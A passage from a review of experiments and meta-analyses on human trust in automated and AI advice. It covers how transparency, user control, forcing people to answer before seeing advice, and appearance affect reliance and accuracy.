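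Short's own two experiments vary whether the reasons can reveal the error, which also matters for checking. Participants decided whether to close a school because of forecast snow, using an automated forecast that was right 70% or 90% of the time. Some also saw the raw data behind the forecast. In the first experiment, with 208 people, the forecast failed only because weather is hard to predict, so the data supported it even when it turned out wrong. In the second, with 163 people, the errors came from miscalculation, so the data could reveal them.

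Checking the data should help far more in the second experiment than in the first, where even a perfect check would have found no fault. But Short reports high trust in the forecasts with or without the data, and only a trend for transparency to help more when reliability was lower. People already know weather forecasts well, so the display may have had little room to change their opinion.

### Two meta-analyses that disagree

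Reviews of the wider research reach different conclusions. The most favourable is a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens. Short reports its average effects for transparency compared with less or none, presumably in standard deviations.

| | All studies | Routine operation | When automation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
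| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

The last column is the most relevant to wrong advice. When automation failed, transparency increased trust and dependence more than in routine operation, but reduced errors less than half as much. The competence route predicts greater dependence on a failing system. But people still made fewer errors, so they can't simply have followed the system more blindly. Perhaps the averages for dependence and errors came from different studies, or some studies measured dependence once the system was working again, when relying on it was sensible.

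Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, is much more doubtful. She found 46 experiments that met her criteria, which included random assignment and a situation with some uncertainty and vulnerability, and sorted them by what they compared. The simplest compared a display that included a particular type of information about the automation with the same display without it.

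In her *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, the results of ten studies, apparently of this simple kind, were not enough to conclude that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies. In her own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine-learning model. She found no evidence that showing the model's reasons improved reliance or performance, though such a small study could easily miss a benefit.

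Ten studies may be too few to detect a real average benefit. Suppose that transparency improves performance by 0.3 standard deviations on average, that the true effect varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that each study measures its own effect with a standard error of 0.3. If ten studies averaged 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.7, which includes zero. With 81 studies, the number that Rajabiyazdi gives for Sargent and colleagues, it would run from about 0.15 to 0.45. The results of both meta-analyses could therefore reflect the same modest benefit.

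In this example, transparency would also make performance worse in about 31% of systems, assuming the true effects follow a bell curve. This is close to the main concern of Rajabiyazdi, who argues that there is little evidence for transparency as a general principle designers can apply to any new system. A positive average wouldn't resolve this concern.

The two also pooled different things. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Sargent and colleagues counted raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about the aid's algorithm as forms of transparency. Raw data may help people do the task even if they ignore the aid, so some of the benefit could come from knowing more about the problem rather than the system. Rajabiyazdi's simple comparison leaves less room for this, but it would not detect any benefit that appears only when several kinds of information are combined, as in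 the Australian high-transparency display.

Unpublished studies with disappointing results could also explain part of the gap. An average reduction in errors of about one standard deviation is very large for a change to a display. In the 2024 Australian experiment, d' improved by between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. The measures aren't identical, but the difference is big enough to suggest that the larger meta-analysis is missing such studies or includes some much more effective kinds of help. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed publication bias in her own set of studies.

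The narrative review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) falls between the two. Across its 17 experiments, the trend is generally favourable but varies with the task. Short adds that several studies in the review found no gain in accuracy and none found a significant loss. The most plausible reading of all three seems to be a modest average benefit that depends heavily on the display and the task. The Australian results suggest that much of this benefit comes from helping people accept correct advice.

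### Reasons as a sign of competence

Some experiments offer more direct evidence that people can rely on a system's explanations instead of checking its advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people with a more transparent aid verified its advice less often and were no more accurate. Checking less without losing accuracy saves time, so this isn't necessarily a problem. But when the stakes were higher, people verified more and rejected more of the wrong advice, so more checking could have caught some of the errors they missed at lower stakes.

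According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that when a system was more transparent, people rejected its wrong advice less often and were worse at telling correct advice from wrong. If the explanations had only made the system seem more competent, people's ability to tell the two apart should not have changed, so the explanations may also have distracted them from the evidence they needed.

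Whenever the Recommender's advice was wrong, its graph also gave a false account of the mission, which makes it a test of misleading explanations. Students with the graph accepted 27% of the wrong advice on average, compared with 28% for students without it. Taking the graph at face value should have led students to accept more wrong advice, so either few students were misled, or enough others used the graph to catch errors to make up for it.

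Explanations in words have produced clearer signs of the second route. Both the language models' longer answers and the reasons given for the soldier-spotting aid's errors made people more confident, whether or not that confidence was warranted. But both kinds of explanation had real content. To show that the mere presence of reasons raises trust, an experimenter would have to compare these explanations with ones that contain nothing useful.

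If people read reasons as a sign of competence, even a short rationale should make a system seem more intelligent. Mao and colleagues tested this in July 2026, in the experiment with 270 Reddit users that also varied how many functions an AI assistant displayed. Participants saw a Reddit discussion of an article about COVID-19 vaccines, with the assistant's summary beside it. For some, the assistant also tagged the topic and checked facts. About half the participants also saw a panel headed "Why this analysis", which briefly explained why the assistant had produced its output.

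The rationale did not reliably raise perceived intelligence or ratings of the assistant's ability or integrity. The estimated effect on perceived intelligence was slightly negative and almost zero, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the study could rule out an increase of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. Ratings of the assistant's benevolence were a little higher with the rationale, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If the difference is real, people may take an explanation as a sign of goodwill more than of skill.

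A quarter of the people who had the panel later said that the assistant had given no explanation, so many may have skimmed past it. The study is therefore a fair test of adding a small panel to a busy page, but a weaker test of what people infer from reasons they have read. Mao and colleagues also cite an earlier driving-simulator study in which greater transparency did raise perceived intelligence, though someone in a moving car has more reason to wonder what the system is doing than someone scrolling through Reddit.

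The researchers had checked the assistant's text for accuracy beforehand, and participants rated the assistant without having to act on what it wrote. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that a short rationale improves people's overall view of the assistant, but it does not show whether a rationale would make them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

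## How much control the user keeps

In most of the experiments so far, a system gave advice and a person decided what to do with it. Designers can divide the work in other ways, and Hoff and Bashir's remaining design feature, level of control, covers these choices. However, people use "control" to mean at least three different things.

A user's control over automation depends on how much of the task the system does, whether the user can change the result, and when the user sees it. A designer can change each of these separately, and they affect trust and reliance in different ways. Software that reads chest scans, for example, can mark suspicious areas and leave the diagnosis to the doctor, or it can make the diagnosis itself. It can let the doctor change the result or require the doctor to accept it. It can also show the result at once or hold it back until the doctor has recorded an opinion.

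In a model widely used in human factors research, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) divide automation into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be more or less automated at each stage. A cruise control that advises the driver to brake leaves the last stage to the driver, whereas one that brakes by itself automates all four. The cruise control that brakes by itself requires more trust, because bad advice does no harm unless the driver follows it.

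### Cruise control that informs or takes over

*Trust in Smart Systems* (Verberne, Ham and Midden, 2012) compared these kinds of cruise control. How trustworthy and acceptable people found a system depended on both its level of automation and whether it shared the driver's goals. But safety was one of the goals, so a system with different priorities from the driver's may simply have looked dangerous.

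*Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads* therefore repeated the experiment without the safety goal. Sixty-one people ranked comfort, energy efficiency and speed by importance, then read descriptions of three systems. The first informed the driver when and how hard to brake or accelerate. The second braked and accelerated for the driver and gave information about what it was doing, and the third did the same without giving any information. All three systems had the same priorities as the participant for half of the people, and the reverse order for the other half.

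On a seven-point scale, people rated the trustworthiness of the system that only informed them at 4.78, the one that acted and informed them at 4.10, and the one that acted silently at 3.65. The rating therefore fell by 0.68 points when the system took over the pedals, and by another 0.45 when it did so silently. The second drop is an effect of transparency, since both systems that took over did the same amount of driving.

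People trusted the system that only gave information more than the other two, but they did not find it significantly more acceptable than either. Perhaps they were willing to give up some trust in return for less work. Drivers also have reason to be warier of a system that acts, even if it is right just as often, because they have less chance to stop its mistakes.

Systems that shared the driver's goals scored 4.40 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.95 for systems with the reverse priorities. The difference is significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance which group will score higher. The effect on acceptability was clearer (0.58 compared with −0.10, on a scale from −2 to 2).

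Verberne and colleagues expected this result because people tend to trust other people who share their values. The result can also be explained without assuming that people respond socially to machines. Lee and See define trust in terms of the user's goals, so someone in a hurry has good reason to put less trust in a car whose lowest priority is speed. But shared goals don't show how often the car will brake at the right moment, and the participants in this experiment didn't drive one.

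### The right to edit a forecast

Another way to give users control is to let them change a system's output while the system still does most of the work. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether this makes people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. They had previously found that many people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they have also seen it outperform a human, a tendency they call algorithm aversion.

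In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 American high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They earned more for better forecasts, and they knew that a statistical model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants had to decide at the start whether to use the model's forecasts or only their own. Among participants who could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use them. That rose to 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

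The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted change.

| Permitted change to each forecast | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles can improve accuracy only slightly. If the model misses by 17.5 percentiles on average, someone who always adjusted in the right direction would still miss by at least 15.5. Yet nearly as many people chose to use the model with this limit as with a limit of 10 percentiles, and those limited to 2 didn't use the full allowance. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but care little about how much. They didn't test limits below 2 percentiles or above 10, so this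 may not hold outside that range.

Other researchers have found the same effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day. When people couldn't change the model's predictions, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% when they could adjust each one by up to 50 bikes. Showing some participants graphs of how the model used each piece of information made little difference (64% chose the model with the graphs and 60% without), although they saw the graphs only once, before the task began.

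Users may value control over an algorithm's output more than control over its design. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* reports that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could change its output, but that giving them a say in its design had only a limited effect.

### Did people become better calibrated?

In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could edit the model's forecasts made smaller errors on average than people who had to take or leave them, mainly because more of them used the model. Many people had been rejecting the model even though it forecast better than they did, so the option to edit corrected a case of under-reliance.

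Being able to edit the model's forecasts gave people no new information about its accuracy, since everyone had already heard its average error. In the first two experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues also found no interesting differences between the groups in how accurate people thought the model was or how confident they were in it. This is the reverse of the navigation experiment, where only trust ratings detectably changed. It also fits poorly with Hoff and Bashir's model, because reliance changed a lot and perceived performance apparently didn't.

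A further experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues suggests that people are more willing to rely on any imperfect source, whether it is a person or an algorithm, if they can change what it gives them. They offered people either a model's forecasts or those of another participant, and described both as missing by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the other participant's from 21% to 41%.

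The right to edit seems to make people more willing to accept a model's estimates, so its value depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose that people miss by 25 percentiles on their own and a model misses by 18. If the right to edit raises the share who use the model from 47% to 70%, the average error falls by about 1.6 percentiles, ignoring the effect of the edits themselves. If the model misses by 32, the same rise in use increases the average error by about 1.6 percentiles. None of these experiments offered people a model less accurate than they were, so they can't show whether people would have refused one.

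One experiment hints that letting people edit a model's forecasts may improve their calibration as well as their acceptance of the model. In their third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues required 818 people to use the model, with or without the right to edit, and then told them their average error. For the next round, 30% of those who had been able to edit chose to use the model with no changes, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. People who had edited also rated the model higher relative to themselves. They may have learned that their edits weren't helping. However, the other group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had no feedback on how well they could do.

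### What the edits did to accuracy

In the first round of the same experiment, where the experimenters assigned the method, people who could freely edit the model's predictions made significantly larger errors than people who had to use them unchanged. People who could adjust them by at most 10 percentiles fell in between. In the second round, those who chose limited editing missed by 17.9 percentiles, about the same as those who used the unchanged model (18.2). Those who chose free editing missed by 20.3, and those who relied only on themselves missed by 24.5. The best argument for allowing only limited edits is therefore that it gets people to use the model while preventing them from making its predictions much less accurate.

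Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, looked more closely at which forecasts people changed, partly because European Union rules on automated decisions call for a person who can step in when the system goes wrong. They gave 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, the same task of predicting maths results. Participants chose between recommendations from a model and from another person. The two sets were almost identical, and participants knew they were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when the recommendation automatically became their answer, and 73% of the time when they could adjust it.

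The adjustments made the answers slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 when people couldn't make any. But people who could make adjustments were more confident in their own estimates (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

They also changed the worst recommendations less often, and by less, than the rest. They changed 60% of the worst quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles off, and 64% of the others. When they changed one of the worst, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the others. If leaving a recommendation alone counts as accepting it, they accepted 40% of the worst and 36% of the others. This gives a d' of about −0.1, which means they were no better than chance at spotting large errors, and perhaps a little worse.

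This may reflect a lack of information rather than carelessness. A model based on a student's profile makes its largest errors on students who did surprisingly well or badly for someone with that profile, and a person who sees only the same profile can't tell who those students are. A teacher who knew that a student had been ill on the day of the test might have corrected the model very well. Participants also got no feedback during the task, so they couldn't learn from experience. In the bike experiment, 68 of the 280 participants did better than the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions, so some people can evidently improve on a forecast they are free to change. On average, though, even those who could change the predictions by any amount missed by 100 bikes, while the model's advertised error was about 80.

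Sele and Chugunova asked participants how often a human should monitor important decisions by algorithms. The average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). People may want human oversight for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone to hold responsible. But being able to step in does little to protect people from errors they can't see, and it may make them feel safer than they are.

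### Correcting a model's mistakes

Users can also exercise control by correcting a system so that it does better in future, as when a photo app asks its owner to confirm which faces it has found. This kind of control can make people think worse of a system. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that people who gave feedback to a simulated system for detecting objects in images trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response.

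The same researchers studied the question again in three experiments, reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026). In each, the system's accuracy stayed at 80%. In the first, 107 people checked 90 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also had to delete bad boxes and draw the missing ones. Some believed the system was learning from their answers, and others that the answers were for quality control.

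According to the abstract, correcting the system lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but the results of this experiment are weaker. The difference in perceived accuracy fell just short of significance (p = .050), and the difference in trust wasn't significant either. People who redrew the boxes did think the system had changed more for the worse. Two of the four groups were participants from the 2020 experiment, so this isn't an independent replication. Whether people believed the system was learning made no difference.

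Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it easier to remember. Someone who spends ten seconds redrawing a box will recall that mistake better than the images that needed no work, so they will overestimate how often the system fails.

The other two experiments used a more subjective task. A system classified passages as coming from history or computer science textbooks and highlighted the five words that had contributed most to its decision. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history, whereas a box around a face has only one right place. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the classification and rated the words, and some also chose better words. The kind of feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy, either among the 144 online workers in the first of these experiments or among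 the 94 students in the second.

Honeycutt and colleagues propose that giving feedback on a subjective matter feels less like correcting a faulty machine and more like teaching it to think as the user does. This would help reconcile their earlier result with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also imposed their own judgement on a forecast. But the evidence is weak. The face and text tasks differed in other ways, most obviously because the highlighted words partly explained the system's decisions, and no experiment varied subjectivity within a single task. The first effect was also so marginal that the difference between the tasks could be due to chance.

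Whether people have a choice may also matter. Participants in these experiments had to give whatever feedback their group required, whereas Dietvorst's participants could leave any forecast alone. People may value being allowed to edit a forecast but find 90 compulsory edits tedious.

The clearest result, which the experiments weren't designed to study, is that people thought the system's accuracy changed when it hadn't. In the face task, they thought it became less accurate from the first round to the last. In both text experiments, they thought it became more accurate, including those who gave no feedback. Evidently, people can perceive a steady record as improving or worsening even when they check every answer themselves.

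### Answering before seeing the advice

The remaining kind of control is over timing. A designer can make users think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking them to give their own first. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses for a similar purpose. Researchers call these techniques cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, habitual decisions and prompt people to reason.

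Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They argued that people rarely study an AI's explanations, as some of the transparency experiments also suggest. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

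Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one also gave a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. Three forcing designs withheld the suggestion at first. One had people answer before seeing it and then let them change their answer, one made them wait 30 seconds, and one showed it only if they clicked a button. The forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the table combines them.

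| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

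The forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice by a quarter. But people who used them still did much worse on the questions where the advice was wrong than people with no AI, and they did no better overall than users of the ordinary designs.

The averages suggest that this is because the forcing designs' gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and on those the forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 percentage points. On the other three quarters, accuracy must have fallen by about 5 points, from about 72% with the ordinary designs to about 67%. By this rough calculation, d' rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and c moved from about −0.5 to −0.2, meaning that people became somewhat better at telling good advice from bad but also less willing to accept advice in general. Part of the rise in d' may just reflect people using their own knowledge more,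 which the designs were meant to encourage.

If the same rates held for other systems, the forcing designs would improve decisions when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time and worsen them when it was right more often. The exact figure means little, because the 5-point loss could be partly chance and people would probably behave differently with a more reliable AI. But the direction is plausible, since making people doubt advice does more harm when the advice is nearly always right. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the 2021 result as better decisions with less usability, but decisions improved only on the questions where the AI was wrong.

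Later tests have had mixed results. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, shown either before or after they gave their own judgement. Wrong support did more harm when it came first, which favours asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Forcing people to think may not help much if, as with the maths results, they have little to go on besides the recommendation.

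### When users prefer the worse design

In the table, users found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the overall differences in trust and in wanting to use the system were small and not significant. This is weaker than the finding for which Buçinca and colleagues are often cited, that people dislike the designs that protect them. Some of the drop may also have nothing to do with better judgement. People tend to take ease of use as a sign of competence, and a system that spends 30 seconds "processing the image" may just look slow.

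Comparing ratings with performance gives stronger evidence. The more people trusted the AI and wanted to use it, the worse they did on the questions where it was wrong. Higher trust was correlated with choosing the wrong ingredient on the AI's advice, but not with choosing the right one. Trust may not have caused these errors, since people who find the task hard may both trust the AI more and miss more of its mistakes. Still, a company that chose a design by asking users which they liked would have had some reason to avoid the forcing designs and none to choose them.

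The forcing designs were unpopular mainly among people who say they enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In the half of the sample that scored higher on this trait, trust fell from 3.89 with the ordinary designs to 3.56 with the forcing ones, and people also wanted to use the system less. In the other half, trust was 3.93 with both. Yet the higher-scoring half seem to have gained at least as much from the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, they got both the ingredient and its best replacement right more often, with the share of questions rising from 2% to 11%. The other half went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both halves improved by about 20 percentage points on finding the ingredient alone.

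## How large the effects are and how long they last

In the driving simulator experiment, missed vehicles lowered trust four times as much as the faulty radio buttons did. One experiment can't show whether that ratio is typical, so several groups of researchers have pooled many studies to compare the effect of a system's performance with the effects of its other properties.

### Robots, automation and AI

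*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) sorts possible influences on trust into those that come from the person, the robot and the surroundings. It divides the robot's influences into performance (such as reliability and false-alarm rate) and attributes (such as personality, human-likeness and how near the robot is). Attributes roughly cover what Hoff and Bashir call appearance and communication style, although they don't list nearness.

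In correlational studies, trust correlated with performance at .34 (95% confidence interval .25 to .43) and with attributes at .03 (−.09 to .15). In experiments, performance changed trust by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, and attributes by 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65).

The experimental and correlational studies found effects of similar size for performance, since a difference of 0.71 standard deviations is equivalent to a correlation of about .33. For attributes, the experimental difference was 0.47, about two-thirds as large as for performance. That is equivalent to a correlation of about .23, far more than the near-zero .03 in the correlational studies. One possible reason is that experimenters choose robots that look or behave very differently, whereas people in a correlational study may differ only slightly in how they see the same robot.

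Performance had a larger effect than attributes in the experiments, but this difference is also uncertain. The performance average comes from two studies, with effects of 0.71 and 0.74, and Hancock and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. If the 554 participants had formed two equal groups, the interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.88, which overlaps with the one for attributes. The effects of attributes also varied a lot between studies. If they follow a bell curve with the published spread, about one in seven changes to attributes would lower trust.

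An update, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2020), kept the three groups and found more individual influences within them. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended the approach to automation in general. Across 164 pairwise effects from 30 studies, the average effect was 0.53 standard deviations for properties of the automation and 0.49 for properties of the person. Across another 63 effects from 16 correlational studies, the average correlations were .41 and .16, respectively.

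The figures for automation combine performance with design, so they don't show how much each contributed. These averages can also be unstable. In the 2011 robot experiments, the effect corresponding to the figure for people was −0.02, based on only two studies.

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) pooled 65 articles and again separated the AI's performance from its attributes. Reliability predicted trust, and so did human-likeness and some other factors unrelated to how well the AI performed.

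Yu's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (2025), reports more recent figures for AI from a meta-analysis of 104 articles. The table gives correlations with trust, corrected for measurement error, with 95% intervals. "Interaction quality" means how good the AI is to interact with, and is Yu's closest category to ease of use.

| | Performance | Transparency | Interaction quality |
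|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | .24 (.18 to .30) | .26 (.21 to .31) | .31 (.10 to .53) |
| Correlational studies | .36 (.25 to .47) | .47 (.12 to .81) | .42 (.08 to .77) |
| Experiments | .15 (.09 to .20) | .25 (.20 to .30) | .09 (−.08 to .26) |

Across all studies, human-likeness had a correlation of .32 (.22 to .42) with trust, higher than that for performance. In experiments, transparency had a larger effect than performance, and their intervals barely overlap. Hancock and colleagues found the reverse with robots, where performance had the largest effect. A correlation of .15 equals about 0.3 standard deviations, less than half the effect of performance in the robot experiments.

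All three effects were smaller in experiments than in correlational studies, probably in part because people who trust a system also rate its performance and manner more highly. The effect of performance was .28 when researchers measured trust as an attitude and .14 when they measured it as behaviour, which fits the earlier finding that reliability changes trust ratings more than it changes dependence.

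The link with perceived performance was much stronger. Yu found a correlation of .70 (.61 to .79) between people's trust in the AI and their ratings of its ability, as Hoff and Bashir's model would predict, although both ratings may reflect one general opinion of the AI.

In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) compared several features in a single statistical model, using 287 effects from 136 studies. They measured how readily people accepted an AI system instead of a human, which isn't the same as trust. Acceptance was 0.48 standard deviations higher for AI that people saw as more capable than humans. It was 0.38 lower for human-like AI and 0.34 lower for AI that acted by itself instead of advising. The AI's reliability made no significant difference.

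The model is weak evidence that reliability doesn't matter or that human-likeness puts people off, because it mostly compares different studies with each other, and those with human-like AI may also have differed in their tasks or participants. Only 18 of the 287 effects involved human-like AI. The negative result for human-likeness is also compatible with a positive effect on trust, because a face might make people trust an AI system more than they would a plain one while drawing attention to how far it falls short of a person.

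### Why the comparisons are fragile

The main problem is that the size of an effect depends on how strongly the experimenter varied the cause, and pooling more studies wouldn't solve it. Suppose trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises by half a point for each percentage point of reliability, and a friendly face adds 8 points. People's ratings have a standard deviation of 20. An experimenter who compares aids that are right 100% and 60% of the time will find that reliability changes trust by 20 points, or 1 standard deviation. The face changes it by 0.4 standard deviations, so reliability looks more than twice as important. Another experimenter compares aids that are right 85% and 75% of the time and finds that reliability changes trust by only 0.25 standard deviations, so the face now looks more important, even though people respond to reliability and faces the same way in both experiments.

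The car with the faulty screen has the same problem. If trust falls in proportion to the number of misses, a car that missed one vehicle instead of three would lose about 0.45 points of trust, not much more than the 0.34 points lost because of the faulty screen.

Friendliness has no percentage scale as reliability does, so nobody can say whether a change from gears to a smiling doctor is larger or smaller than a change from 90% to 80% accuracy. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by varying both in the same experiment and expressing the design's effect as the change in reliability that would affect trust equally. On the same assumption of proportionality, the faulty screen reduced trust in the car as much as a drop of about 6 percentage points in the share of vehicles the car detected. That figure would apply only to this task and these two screens, but it is easier to interpret than a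 standardised effect.

Few studies vary both reliability and design, so the meta-analyses mostly take the effect of each from different studies. Those studies also have different participants, and a standardised effect depends on how much participants' ratings vary. For example, a 5-point rise in trust would be half a standard deviation among similar students, if the standard deviation of their ratings is 10, but a quarter among members of the public, where it is 20.

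People also have to find out about a system's errors before those errors can affect their trust. Yu found that performance correlated with trust at .40 in offline studies and .21 in online ones. Online participants may more often read about a system's performance, or see a few examples of it, instead of working with the system for long. People can take in a picture immediately, so short studies may overstate the effect of appearance relative to that of performance.

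Comparing averages from different meta-analyses can be misleading. A large 2023 meta-analysis put the effect of transparency on trust at 0.81 standard deviations, more than the 0.71 that Hancock and colleagues found for robot performance, but this doesn't show that users care more about explanations than about whether a robot works. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) found a moderate positive correlation between the two across 90 studies. The average effect for human-like robots was about half a standard deviation, close to the 0.47 for robot attributes. These effects are large enough to matter to a designer, but the evidence doesn't support a fixed ranking of design against reliability.

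### Does experience wear the effect away?

Hancock and colleagues note that researchers had measured trust in robots almost exclusively by asking people once, after an interaction. A single rating can't show whether a design feature's effect on trust would last through a month of use.

One prediction is that appearance affects trust most at the start, when users have little else to go on, and less as they see more right and wrong answers. Suppose users expect an attractive aid to be right 90% of the time and a plain one 70%, but both are right 80% of the time. If this first impression carries as much weight as ten observed answers, the gap between users' estimates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10 after 10 answers, and to 2 after 90.

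The rival prediction is that a first impression affects how people interpret what they see later. *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* traces this idea to social psychology, where first impressions of people can persist despite contrary evidence. A user who likes an aid might blame its mistake on a difficult question. If users of the attractive aid dismissed a quarter of its errors this way, they would eventually believe that it was right about 84% of the time, while users of the plain aid would settle on 80%. The gap would shrink at first, as in the other prediction, but it would level off at about 4 points.

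Liking could instead make errors more disappointing, as it may have done with the attractive navigation display. To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment needs repeated use, some visible errors and enough time to show whether the gap disappears or levels off.

### Seven weeks with a coffee machine

Studies of looks and usability provide some evidence about repeated use. *Visual aesthetics and user experience* (Sauer and Sonderegger, 2022) describes an experiment in which the benefit of an attractive mobile phone design for perceived usability disappeared over two weeks of testing. In another, an unattractive website's disadvantage weakened with repeated use within one session. In a third, looks affected perceived usability only before people had used the product. All three results fit the first prediction.

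Their own experiment lasted longer. Once a week for seven weeks, 110 people, mostly psychology students, visited a laboratory to carry out three tasks on an expensive automatic coffee machine. Some used the machine with its original design, and others used it with a covering that people in a pilot study had rated the least attractive of five. For half of the participants, the researchers also made the machine harder to use by reducing its display's contrast and replacing labels such as "Espresso" with numbers.

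People rated the machine that was harder to use as less usable. The machine's looks had no significant effect on perceived usability overall, and their effect did not change significantly over time. Looks also had no significant effect on workload, emotional distress, speed or ratings of the coffee. Because the experiment found no significant overall effect of looks, it doesn't show such an effect fading.

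People rated the easier version of the machine as more attractive. The harder version slowed people down most in the first two weeks. In some later weeks its users were as fast as everyone else, evidently because they had learned to work around the poor interface.

Several things could explain why Sauer and Sonderegger found no effect of looks. They deliberately avoided very ugly designs, since few real products look like that. With about 55 people for each design, they could also easily have missed an effect smaller than half a standard deviation. They suggest that looks may matter more for products that people identify with. People are probably more likely to identify with a phone they carry everywhere than with a coffee machine in a university laboratory.

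### Four days with a patient portal

*Exploring the Boundary Conditions* compared designs that differed more in attractiveness. In a pilot study, people rated the attractive version of a medical practice's website 5.3 out of 10 for overall attractiveness and the unattractive one 2.2. In the main experiment, 117 people each used one version on four consecutive days to look up a blood test result, find out what a patient owed and book an appointment. Some versions were easy to use, and others had unclear labels, small text and more pages to click through.

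Usability ratings depended on how easy the site was to use and on the day of testing, but not on the site's looks. Ratings rose over the four days even for the hard versions. On average, people completed about 0.4 of the three tasks correctly on the hard versions and about 1.3 on the easy ones, and success did not improve significantly with practice. Nobody told participants whether they had completed a task correctly, so they may have felt more competent without becoming so. If trust behaves similarly, a rise in trust over several days of use could reflect familiarity rather than a better understanding of the system.

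On the first day, the attractive and unattractive sites differed in how often people succeeded, failed or gave up, but the difference was not significant across all four days combined. This fits the idea that appearance matters most at the start, but it is weak evidence that the effect changed.

### From ease of use to trust

Both experiments mainly measured how usable a product was, and neither measured trust in automation. The products also didn't give advice that might be wrong. Still, the results make it harder to assume that the beautiful cash machines' advantage would appear with other products, or last if it did.

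The effect of looks on trust could well last longer than any effect on perceived usability. Someone who presses a button and gets the wrong menu learns at once that the machine is awkward, but someone who follows wrong medical advice may not find out for months, if ever, so experience may do little to correct a first impression. In the diabetes study, people got feedback after every question and still depended more on the doctor version. However, that result is an average over 30 questions, so the effect could have been large at the start and gone by the end.

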